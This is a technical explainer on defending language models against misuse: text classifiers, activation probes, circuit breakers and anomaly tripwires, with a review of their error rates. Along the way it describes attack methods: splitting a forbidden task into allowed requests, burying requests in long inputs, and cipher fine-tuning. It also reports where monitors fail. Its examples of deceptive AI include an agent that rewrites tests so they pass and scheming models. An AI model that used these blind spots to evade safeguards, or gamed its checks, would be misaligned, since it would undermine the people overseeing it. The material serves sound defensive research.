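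The distinction between source code and compiled programs is an imperfect substitute for judging a user's purpose. Anyone can download the source code of an open-source program, including people who want to attack its users, while a hospital that wants to check a supplier's software may have only the compiled version. For source code, the new rule also seems to drop the earlier restriction on flaws that only the strongest models can find. The classifiers still have to assess purpose, because malware analysis, which is in the benign tier, often involves studying a compiled program. They must distinguish someone who wants to understand a malicious program from someone looking for a way into a legitimate one.

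To build these classifiers, Anthropic started with exchanges that violated the policy and varied them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most, then repeatedly added attacks from automated testers. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every harmful example in Anthropic's coverage test and blocked defensive vulnerability finding less often than Fable 5's did. A language model graded the real traffic used in the vulnerability comparison, so that result partly measures whether two models apply the policy the same way.

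### How failure shows

A classifier that relies too much on vocabulary blocks harmless requests from experts. Sharma and colleagues' chemistry classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam set, but 26% of those in GPQA, which contains much harder science questions, though none of the questions asked for a weapon. In ordinary users' conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4%, about nine times the increase across all traffic. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is that small models don't understand advanced chemistry well enough to recognize harmless questions. The builder won't find the opposite error, missing a dangerous request phrased in everyday words, without writing test cases that avoid the usual terms.

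Gaps between categories are harder to notice, because each classifier can meet its own specification. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover scams that involve no malware, automated CAPTCHA solving or theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. A fraud that combines several of them could go unblocked because it doesn't clearly fit any classifier's category.

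Requests in permitted categories can also combine to produce a forbidden result, as Glukhov and colleagues predicted. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaches. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into requests that the policy allowed individually. Only four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, each with the help of a second, weaker model. When testers stated their objective, the safeguards blocked the request. The classifiers had applied the policy correctly to each request, so retraining them on the same policy would not have prevented the result.

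There is little evidence on other languages. Sharma and colleagues included translations in their training data, which should help with direct equivalents but perhaps less with slang. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in seven languages, but without the classifiers, so the tests measure the model's own refusals. A builder would have to translate a labelled test set and compare detection rates across languages. OpenAI's guide suggests human review when regional or language differences make the policy ambiguous.

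Long agent tasks are also hard to classify. A model may work for hours, running commands and reading thousands of lines of output, and the harmful step may be a tiny part of the record. Sharma and colleagues tested only a chatbot with preset questions, not long agent tasks. Anthropic weighted the training data for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers towards long tasks because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse.

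The other problem is false alarms, which become more likely in longer tasks if the classifier stops at the first high score. If each harmless passage had a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a task with 500 passages would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Real passages aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but a false-alarm rate measured on short chats still doesn't directly apply to agents.

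## Training a probe on the model's activations

A probe reuses vectors that the guarded model has already computed, so it needs far less computation than a text classifier. For a model with 46 stages and 4,096 numbers per vector, Cunningham and colleagues count about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every stage. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe's computation is small enough for a service to score every token of every exchange. Turning those scores, often thousands per exchange, into one decision is harder.

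### From token scores to a decision

The builder first runs labelled examples through the guarded model and stores the activations from one or more stages. Let *xₜ* be the vector for token *t*. (If the probe uses several stages, *xₜ* is their vectors joined end to end.) A linear probe computes

*zₜ = w · xₜ + b*

The product *w · xₜ* multiplies each number in the vector by its weight and adds up the results, and *b* is a constant. The score *zₜ*, called a logit, can be any number. The function *σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)* turns it into a probability, so a logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Training leaves the guarded model unchanged and adjusts only *w* and *b* to minimise the binary cross-entropy, the same penalty that Sharma and colleagues used for their text classifiers.

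The builder then must choose a pooling rule, which combines the token scores into a single score. Suppose a text has three tokens, each activation has two numbers, *w* = (2, −1), and *b* = −1.

| Token | Activation | Logit | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 1) | −4 | 0.02 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |

If the service flags any text with a pooled probability above 0.5, the decision depends on the rule:

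| Pooling rule | Pooled logit | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.67 | 0.34 | Pass |
| Maximum | 3 | 0.95 | Flag |
| Highest mean of two neighbouring tokens | 1 | 0.73 | Flag |

Order matters only for the sliding window in the last row. If the logits came in the order −1, −4, 3, the two window means would be −2.5 and −0.5, and the text would pass. A run of high scores raises a window's mean more than a single high score among low ones does.

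These differences are much larger for long inputs. Suppose someone puts a harmful request of 20 tokens, each with a logit of 3, into 100,000 tokens of computer code with a logit of −1 each. The mean is −0.999, compared with −1 without the request. The maximum is more likely to give a false positive on a long input, because every additional token is another chance of a stray high score.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, compared several rules on prompts about biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which cost 0.6% as much to run as the guarded model. They then kept the same probe but replaced the mean with a moving average of the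 token probabilities *sₜ*:

*mₜ = 0.5 · sₜ + 0.5 · mₜ₋₁*

The highest *mₜ* became the prompt's score. With this change alone, the probe's performance fell between that of two separate classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model. For another probe, which did about equally well, the researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information. The probe read the activation at the question's last token. This took more compute because the model had to process the extra text.

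Of the methods that add little computation, the strongest was a copy of the model's final stage retrained as a classifier, rather than a probe. It reuses all the computation before that stage. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that needed 25% as much computation as the guarded model, while needing only an illustrative 4.25% itself (Anthropic keeps the real figures confidential). Retraining more stages, up to 16, brought no clear improvement. The retrained stage matched some separate classifiers on unfamiliar attacks but did worse than them on validation data similar to the training data, so a builder who relied on the validation data would have underrated it. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were a fixed set of dangerous questions in various disguises, and another 2,500 came from people trying to beat other defences, so the ranking could change if attackers targeted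 these classifiers directly.

### When a response turns harmful late

These methods classified complete prompts. A probe that monitors a response as the model generates it has the same problem as Sharma and colleagues' response classifier, because each training label covers a whole exchange.

Two responses might begin with the same harmless paragraph about fertiliser, after which one describes a bomb and the other a vegetable garden. The probe receives identical activations for the shared paragraph, labelled "harmful" in the first response and "harmless" in the second. If it gives the paragraph a probability *p* of being harmful, the two penalties add up to −log *p* − log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.5. Ordinary training therefore pushes the probe towards giving the harmless paragraph a 50% probability of being harmful.

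Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They first smoothed the logits by averaging each one with the 15 before it:

*z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16*

They then gave each position in the exchange its own weight *aₜ* in the training penalty:

*loss = Σₜ aₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))*, where *aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)*

This is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and gives most of the weight to the highest scores. The smaller *τ* is, the more the weight concentrates on those scores. Cunningham and colleagues set *τ* to 1.

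For example, if three positions have smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3, the softmax gives 99.8% of the weight to the last position.

| True course of the response | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Turns harmful at the end | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| Harmless throughout | 1.0 | 3.0 |

In the first row, the probe scores everything correctly. Equal weights penalise it heavily for its low scores at the harmless beginning, while the softmax gives those scores almost no weight. In the second row, the high score is a false alarm, and the softmax triples the penalty. This matches how a service works, because a single flag stops the response. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would not work, since a confident "harmless" score before the harm begins would again incur a large penalty.

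Without smoothing, a single stray token could dominate training, because the softmax concentrates training on the highest scores. In deployment, Cunningham and colleagues use a moving average instead of the 16-token window, because the average requires storing only one number between tokens.

Researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract weapons information. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of attacks through. It beat the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly matched the larger, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of the two training changes helped on its own, and combining them worked best. Using fewer stages made the probe weaker. The probe takes little compute, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate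 classifiers did.

### Inputs of up to a million tokens

Cunningham and colleagues cut off their test exchanges at 20,000 tokens. Google's Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts could fail almost completely at that length. They trained their probes on about 3,200 mostly short examples to detect cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

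The difficulty affected more than simple averaging. An attention probe learns which tokens to take seriously. It first passes each activation through a small neural network to get a vector *yⱼ*. Each of its parts, called heads, has a vector *q* that determines how much a token counts and a vector *v* that determines which way it counts:

*score of one head = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ) · (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)*

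The probe adds up the scores of its heads. If one harmful token has a weight of 3,000 and every other token has a weight of 1, the harmful token receives 97% of the total weight in a 100-token prompt but only 0.3% in a million-token prompt.

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

*score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)*

Harmless text can't dilute a maximum, and each head *h* can respond to a different token. But the maximum can rise as the text gets longer. One version with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. For further experiments, the researchers therefore chose a compromise that computes the attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result. The rest of a long prompt then can't dilute a harmful passage, and one odd token has less influence.

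They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and arrived at variants of MultiMax by itself.

The tests covered nine kinds of prompt, all different in some way from the training data. The harmless ones included ordinary coding requests, questions from people learning about security, and whole code repositories averaging more than 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, the researchers placed a harmful request at the beginning, near the end or at the end of such a repository. Other attacks started with harmless requests and escalated over several turns. The table gives error rates for five of the nine kinds.

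| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Escalating attacks missed | Long harmless code flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Attention probe with 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
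| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

The moving average that worked well in Anthropic's 2025 study caught the long attacks here too, but it flagged about one in seven long harmless prompts. The windowed probe avoided most missed attacks and most false alarms without training on any long prompts. An ordinary attention probe could match it after training on long prompts, but at 22 times the training cost, mostly because of storage. With 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, one stage's activations for a single million-token prompt fill about 8 gigabytes. AlphaEvolve's result is slightly weaker evidence that good design can substitute for data, because the search used some long prompts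 to decide which designs to keep.

Kramár and colleagues combined the nine error rates into an overall ranking, giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack because nearly all real traffic is harmless. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%, the windowed probe 2.64%, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.71%, where lower is better. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. However, the margins of error are wide, and the best probes did not differ significantly from one another. Despite its low combined score, the windowed probe missed a quarter of the escalating attacks and 42% of the attacks that a language model had disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the disguised attacks.

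The pooling rule deserves a builder's attention first. When Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, picking the best run on validation data reduced the combined error by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with a 3.9-point difference between the best design and the averaging probe. The newer designs are worth the extra work only when live traffic differs from the training data. On a group of public datasets without such a difference, the ordinary attention probe did as well as AlphaEvolve's design. The attention probe also takes little compute to run on a growing text, since the service can update two running sums per head for each new token.

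Google has put misuse probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from the researchers' own test sets and are a poor guide to how often the deployed probes flag content. They also cover only prompts, so they don't show how well a windowed probe would monitor a response.

### Training with very few harmful examples

A developer training a probe to detect a new kind of harm may have three confirmed cases and thousands of ordinary exchanges. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this imbalance using spam and dishonest model answers, which are easier to collect than examples of serious misuse. They compared training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with training on a few positive examples and all the available negative ones.

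With one to ten examples of spam, using all 1,750 ordinary emails raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their detection rate rose by 9 percentage points. For dishonest answers, AUROC rose by 0.055 and the detection rate by 3 points. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the improvement in AUROC had almost vanished, so this method mainly helps when such examples are scarce.

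A language model can write additional positive examples. Doubling the set this way helped about as much as doubling it with real examples, but increasing it ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the writing model's style. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer examples.

The evidence for misuse detection is limited. Spam is easy for a modern language model to recognize, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model itself could classify correctly. When they tested the probes on text-message spam instead of email, those trained with few positive examples had a detection rate 3 points lower than those trained on balanced data. Kramár and colleagues had 41 escalating attacks in their training data and still missed many such attacks, which suggests that so few examples may not be enough for a harm that develops over a conversation.

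### Text that the guarded model can decode

A probe takes less compute than a separate classifier, and it may also detect meaning that the classifier can't get from the text. This can happen when a company lets customers fine-tune its models, because a customer could train a model to use a private code and then send it harmful requests in that code. A text classifier that wasn't trained on the code receives only the encoded text, which may look like nonsense or ordinary prose. The fine-tuned model has to decode the request to answer it, so its activations should contain traces of the meaning.

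*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) tested this with seven fine-tuned models that answered harmful requests in code, and with models that had harmless specialities such as protein research. It compared three monitors. The first, an unmodified frontier model instructed to watch for coded messages, had not learned the codes. The second, the fine-tuned model itself, had learned them, but a malicious customer could also have trained it to give false reports. The third, a linear probe on the last token's activation, used the fine-tuned model's understanding without asking the model for a judgment.

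The probe detected harmful requests with over 99% accuracy, including requests written in codes and families of codes absent from its training data. It caught more attacks than the other monitors at every false-alarm rate. Youstra and colleagues describe its false-alarm rates as low to moderate, but that may be too high for a busy service. They had to drop two codes that were more complex because the model couldn't learn to give harmful answers in them. This fits the argument for probes, since an attacker gains nothing from a code the model can't use.

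They also found at least 100 mutually perpendicular directions in the activations that each separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly. They conclude that a single probe may miss harm that shows up along other directions. Perfect separation in so many directions could also mean that the test was fairly easy.

Outside such special cases, it is less certain that probes outperform classifiers that read only the text. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared probes with a simple classifier based only on short letter sequences. On XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On prompts from another source, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. A builder can run the same comparison in an afternoon to test whether a probe detects more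 than vocabulary before claiming that it does.

### Circuit breakers

Researchers have also tried to change harmful activations instead of flagging them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, fine-tuned a model on two sets of text. On harmful text, training pushed the new activations *r′* away from the original ones *r* by minimising

*max(0, cos(r, r′))*

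The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the penalty falls to zero once the new activations no longer point towards the old ones. On harmless text, training minimised the distance between the old and new activations to preserve the model's abilities. After training, a model that began a harmful answer would fail to continue it and instead produce incoherent text or a refusal. Across ten test conditions, the average rate of harmful compliance in Llama-3-8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss on standard tests of ability.

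Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers as highly robust, even against attacks absent from training. However, Kramár and colleagues cite later work, from 2025, in which attackers who knew how a defence worked could bypass most existing guardrails, though this general finding includes no failure rate for circuit breakers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also point out that building robustness into the main model risks side effects on its performance and makes the defence harder to patch. By contrast, a builder can replace a probe without changing the model.

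### Moving a probe to a new model

A probe's weights have meaning only for the activations on which it was trained. A model with a different design may have activation vectors of a different length, and even if the length is the same, the same position can represent something else. However, companies often release several models derived from one base model, and a probe developer would like to avoid training a new probe for each.

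Tsatsos trained probes on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on reasoning written by a stronger model. On XSTest, the probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, which changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. On the second set of prompts, the AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

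This happened even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors' activations. A probe can still work after such a turn. Suppose the two averages differ by (2, 0) in the base model and by (2, 1.15) in the successor. The direction has turned by 30°, but a probe with weights (1, 0) uses only the first number, so it still measures a difference of 2. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. This is more than the angle alone would predict, so the angle is a poor guide to whether an old probe still works.

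The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. At an unchanged threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A builder who checked only the AUROC after an update would have missed the increase. Tsatsos tested only two model families and one distillation method, and each distilled model had the same architecture as its base model. The result therefore doesn't justify moving a probe to an unrelated model.

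The builder needs to keep the labelled examples as well as the probe, so that they can run them through each new release of the model, measure both error rates, reset the threshold and retrain the probe if its ranking has worsened. Retraining takes little data for short prompts, since Kramár and colleagues needed only about 3,200 examples. A separate text classifier avoids most of this work because it doesn't depend on the guarded model's internal vectors.

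## Setting a statistical tripwire without examples of harm

Text classifiers and probes learn from labelled examples of harm, even if only a handful. A builder who has none can still measure some property of ordinary traffic and raise an alarm when a new exchange falls outside the usual range. This kind of fixed condition on a measured quantity is called a tripwire. The choice of measurement matters a great deal, because chatbot conversations vary far more than the system calls that Forrest and colleagues monitored.

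### Perplexity

The simplest measurement is perplexity, which summarises how improbable a text is under a language model:

*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))*

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to a token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 6 means that the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among six equally likely tokens. With invented probabilities, the same four words give very different results in two orders:

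| Text | Token probabilities | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| where is the station | 0.05, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 5.6 |
| station the where is | 0.001, 0.002, 0.0001, 0.05 | 10⁻¹¹ | 562 |

A filter with a threshold of 100 would pass the first text and flag the second.

Perplexity filters attracted attention in 2023, when automated attacks on chatbots relied on strings of tokens that looked like gibberish. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used the small model GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of prompts containing such strings and found that it was extremely high. Many kinds of ordinary prompts also scored high, so they trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length. This dealt with the false alarms, but the training data included examples of attacks.

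*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) also measured perplexity in short windows. If 20 garbled tokens with a perplexity of 562 sit among 980 fluent ones with a perplexity of 5.6, the whole text has a perplexity of only 6.2, but a window covering just the garbled tokens has a perplexity of 562. The paper set the threshold at the highest perplexity found among plainly worded harmful requests. All of those requests passed by design, because the filter was meant to detect the garbled string.

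A lower threshold would not have solved this, because a filter strict enough to flag plainly worded harmful requests would also flag most harmless traffic. Nikolenko and colleagues note that perplexity filters can raise many false alarms even at practical thresholds.

### Distance from normal

Perplexity reduces a text to one number. A vector preserves more information, including what the text is about. It can be an activation of the guarded model or an embedding, which is a vector that a separate model computes for a whole text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. From the vectors of ordinary texts, the builder computes the mean *μ* and the covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new vector *x* is

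*d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))*

Suppose a service records two numbers for each prompt, its length *u* and its count of technical terms *v*, both in standard deviations from the average. Longer prompts usually contain more technical terms, with a correlation of 0.8. The formula then becomes

*d² = (u² − 1.6uv + v²) / 0.36*

| Prompt | (u, v) | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
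| Long, many technical terms | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Long, few technical terms | (2, −2) | 2.8 | 6.3 |

Both prompts are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second breaks the usual relationship between the two numbers, so a threshold of 4 flags only that one.

Vectors in real systems have hundreds or thousands of numbers. With 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a modest sample. Builders can compress the vectors first or add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal to stabilise it.

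A tripwire that flags only vectors far from the centre can also miss unusual vectors close to it. If ordinary vectors have 1,024 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, nearly all of them lie between 30 and 34 units from the centre. A vector at a distance of 10 would be extremely unusual, but the tripwire would not flag it.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a simple measure, the Mahalanobis distance, on embeddings. On five of six collections of harmful requests, it did worse than chance, with an AUROC between 0.22 and 0.41, because harmful prompts tended to lie closer to the centre than ordinary ones. In a separate demonstration with 10,000 safe texts, apparently all from one collection, and 2,000 toxic ones, the AUROC was 0.944. The narrower range of safe text may explain part of the difference, which would fit Sommer and Paxson's advice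 to keep the task narrow.

### What "Trust The Typical" found

Ganguly and colleagues replaced the single distance with a comparison of neighbourhoods. For general use they trained their detector, T3, on about 40,000 texts from public collections of instructions and conversations, with no examples labelled harmful. Three embedding models turn each text into three vectors. For each vector, T3 computes four numbers:

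- whether the new text falls within the neighbourhood of any reference text, which reaches as far as that text's *k*-th nearest neighbour among the reference texts;
- how many such neighbourhoods contain the new text;
- what share of the reference texts falls within the new text's own neighbourhood, which reaches as far as its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other new texts;
- whether that neighbourhood contains any reference text at all.

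This gives 12 numbers per text. A statistical model then learns which combinations are common among safe texts and gives a high score to uncommon ones. The researchers tried two such models. The table shows false-alarm rates for one of them, a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe examples. Each rate is measured at the threshold that catches 95% of the harmful texts.

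| Source of the harmful texts | T3 | Best competing detector |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive social media posts | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| CivilComments, toxic reader comments | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| PolyGuard, coding requests that break a policy | 1.0% | 36.2% |
| AdvBench, direct harmful requests | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest | 87.6% | 73.8% |

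The paper claims a 37-fold reduction in false alarms on OffensEval, measured against a classifier with a 75.2% false-alarm rate. Against the strongest competitor, the toxicity-scoring service Perspective, the reduction is about 26-fold. That is still a large gain, but on XSTest, whose requests are short and plainly worded, T3 would flag nearly nine in ten harmless prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

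The best results may also be partly due to how the researchers built the tests. The harmful and safe texts came from different collections, so a detector could do well by recognising the source. Hateful posts on social media, for example, differ from instructions to an assistant in length, spelling and tone as well as hatefulness. In the coding test, a detector that flagged every request about code would have scored well. The same problem affects the tests in 14 languages, where T3's AUROC was about 0.98, because the paper describes no matching set of harmless prompts in each language. Language can't be the whole explanation, though, since the result for English was just as good.

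The score T3 gives a text also depends on which other texts arrive with it. Two of the four measurements use neighbours among the new texts, and the researchers tested many harmful texts from the same collection together. When they removed those two measurements, the false-alarm rate on four test sets rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. A single harmful request among thousands of harmless ones would have different neighbours, so a builder should test T3 on a realistic mixture before relying on the lower false-alarm rates.

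The processing overhead also needs to be retested. Checking responses every 20 tokens added 1.5% to 6% to processing time, but the guarded model had only 125 million parameters. One of T3's three embedding models is nearly five times that size.

The experiments give qualified support for doing without harmful examples. T3 learned what normal text looks like without any, and Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.9 with as few as 1,000 safe examples. It also detected harmful requests disguised as study questions with an AUROC of 0.98, although that test included only 46 such requests. But people still had to decide which texts were safe. When the researchers used conversations from Anthropic's hh-rlhf collection as the safe set, neither T3 nor any other method did better than chance. Some of those conversations contained long lists of profanities. A builder who collects "normal"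 traffic from a live service has the same problem, because any attacks in the sample will be treated as normal.

Knowledge of harm also helped with borderline requests. For OR-Bench, a test of harmless requests that models often refuse, the researchers trained T3 on 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts. T3 still had a false-alarm rate of 25%, compared with 15% for Llama Guard. Choosing those prompts required someone to know what harmful requests look like. Choosing a threshold that catches 95% of harm also requires that knowledge. With ordinary traffic alone, a builder can set the false-alarm rate but cannot measure the detection rate.

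### Detectors that use harmful examples after all

Several detectors published in 2026 measure entropy or activations and resemble anomaly detectors. Some developers call their detectors "training-free", which means only that building them doesn't involve training a neural network. Harmful examples can still determine what these detectors flag.

The uncertainty that Nikolenko and colleagues tracked across a prompt is called entropy:

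*H = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)*

Entropy is summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Applying the model's final vocabulary step early gives the token probabilities at an intermediate stage. Average entropy was unreliable, with an AUROC from 0.62 to 0.89 across three models on one pair of test sets. A rank correlation between entropy and position in the prompt was steadier, with an AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83. This correlation compares every pair of positions and is the number of pairs in which entropy rises minus the number in which it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. If the entropies are 5, 4, 2 and 3, one pair rises and five fall, so the correlation is (1 − 5) / 6, or −0.67.

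Harmful prompts influenced the choice of depth as well as the direction of the trend. The researchers reported results from about 69% of the way through the three models, the depth that worked best on average. In Gemma, the AUROC of the correlation was 0.80 at that depth but 0.46 at the last stage, so a builder who tried only the last stage would have found nothing useful.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, use Mahalanobis distance on the activations of the response as the model writes it. They compute one distance to a centre of harmless instructions and another to a centre of malicious ones:

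*risk = d(harmless) − d(malicious)*

The score rises when the response moves towards the malicious centre, which the researchers estimated from 10,000 malicious instructions. If the smoothed score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and prompts the guarded model to judge the text. On four open models, the system cut the average success rate of attacks from 52–75% to 2–10%. Harmless text often produces activations that resemble those of malicious instructions, and without the judge, the detector raised the false-alarm rate by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the full system.

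Nearest-neighbour methods can use labels even more directly. The detector in *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) finds the stored examples whose activations are closest to those of a new input. If seven of the ten nearest are malicious, the score at that stage is 0.7. The detector then averages the scores from several stages. The store contains about 20,000 malicious examples and 45,000 harmless ones.

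In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compress activations into a few recurring patterns and train a classifier on labelled jailbreaks. When the classifier finds strong signs of a jailbreak at one stage of the model, the system skips that stage. In a test on a model without its refusal training, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts.

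| Detector | What it measures | How harmful examples enter |
|---|---|---|
| Ganguly and colleagues | Neighbourhoods of embeddings | Not in training; needed to measure the detection rate |
| Nikolenko and colleagues | Trend of entropy across a prompt | Direction of the trend and choice of depth |
| Liu and colleagues | Distance between activations and two centres | One centre, choice of stages |
| Azov and colleagues | Labels of the nearest stored activations | The score itself |
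| Kadali and Papalexakis | Patterns in activations | Classifier training |

The last three are closer to the probes trained on harm labels than to Forrest and colleagues' detector, and like those probes, they are weak against kinds of harm that nobody has labelled.

### Normal answers for abnormal reasons

The detectors above respond to unusual text or activations. Mechanistic anomaly detection has the more ambitious aim of determining whether a model produced its output for the usual internal reasons. Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, proposed the idea in 2022.

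Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests have passed. In the trusted examples, it says this because it has repaired the program, but this time it has rewritten the tests instead. The two reports are identical, so a classifier that reads only the report can't distinguish them. A detector could still flag the second report if the computation that led to it differs from the usual one, even if no one had described this form of cheating in advance.

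*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four sets of text examples for a closely related problem. In each, several measurements indicate success, and the detector has to determine whether the success was real or someone had tampered with the measurements. The paper's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the sets but fell short of the best achievable performance.

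In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tested detectors on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentions one person's name and to make systematic mistakes when it mentions another's. They trained the detectors to recognize what a model's internal features normally look like, and tried many combinations of features and scores. Some combinations separated the two cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers suggest that the technique may suit low-stakes uses but needs further progress before high-stakes ones.

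It is easier to measure whether a model's activations are unusual than whether its reason for an answer is unusual. A harmless question on a new subject may change the activations more than a dishonest answer on a familiar one. This kind of detector therefore needs trusted examples varied enough to cover the legitimate reasons for an answer, and nobody has a general method for checking that they do.

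### Failures missing from the training data

Testing whether a monitor can catch unforeseen harm is hard because developers have trained most safety classifiers on enormous datasets that may already include examples of the harm being tested. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own classifiers, which they call guard models, on 85,164 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then tested the guard models, alone and combined with anomaly detectors, on those seven kinds.

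They computed perplexity with a language model fine-tuned only on safe conversations, and Mahalanobis distance from the activations of the guard model, which had been trained on harm labels. They added the anomaly score to the guard model's score and gave it the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar harm. The combined score therefore depends on examples of harm, but not of the seven excluded failures. The table shows detection rates for a 9-billion-parameter guard model at a 1% false-alarm rate on familiar safe conversations.

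| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity and Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False claims about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

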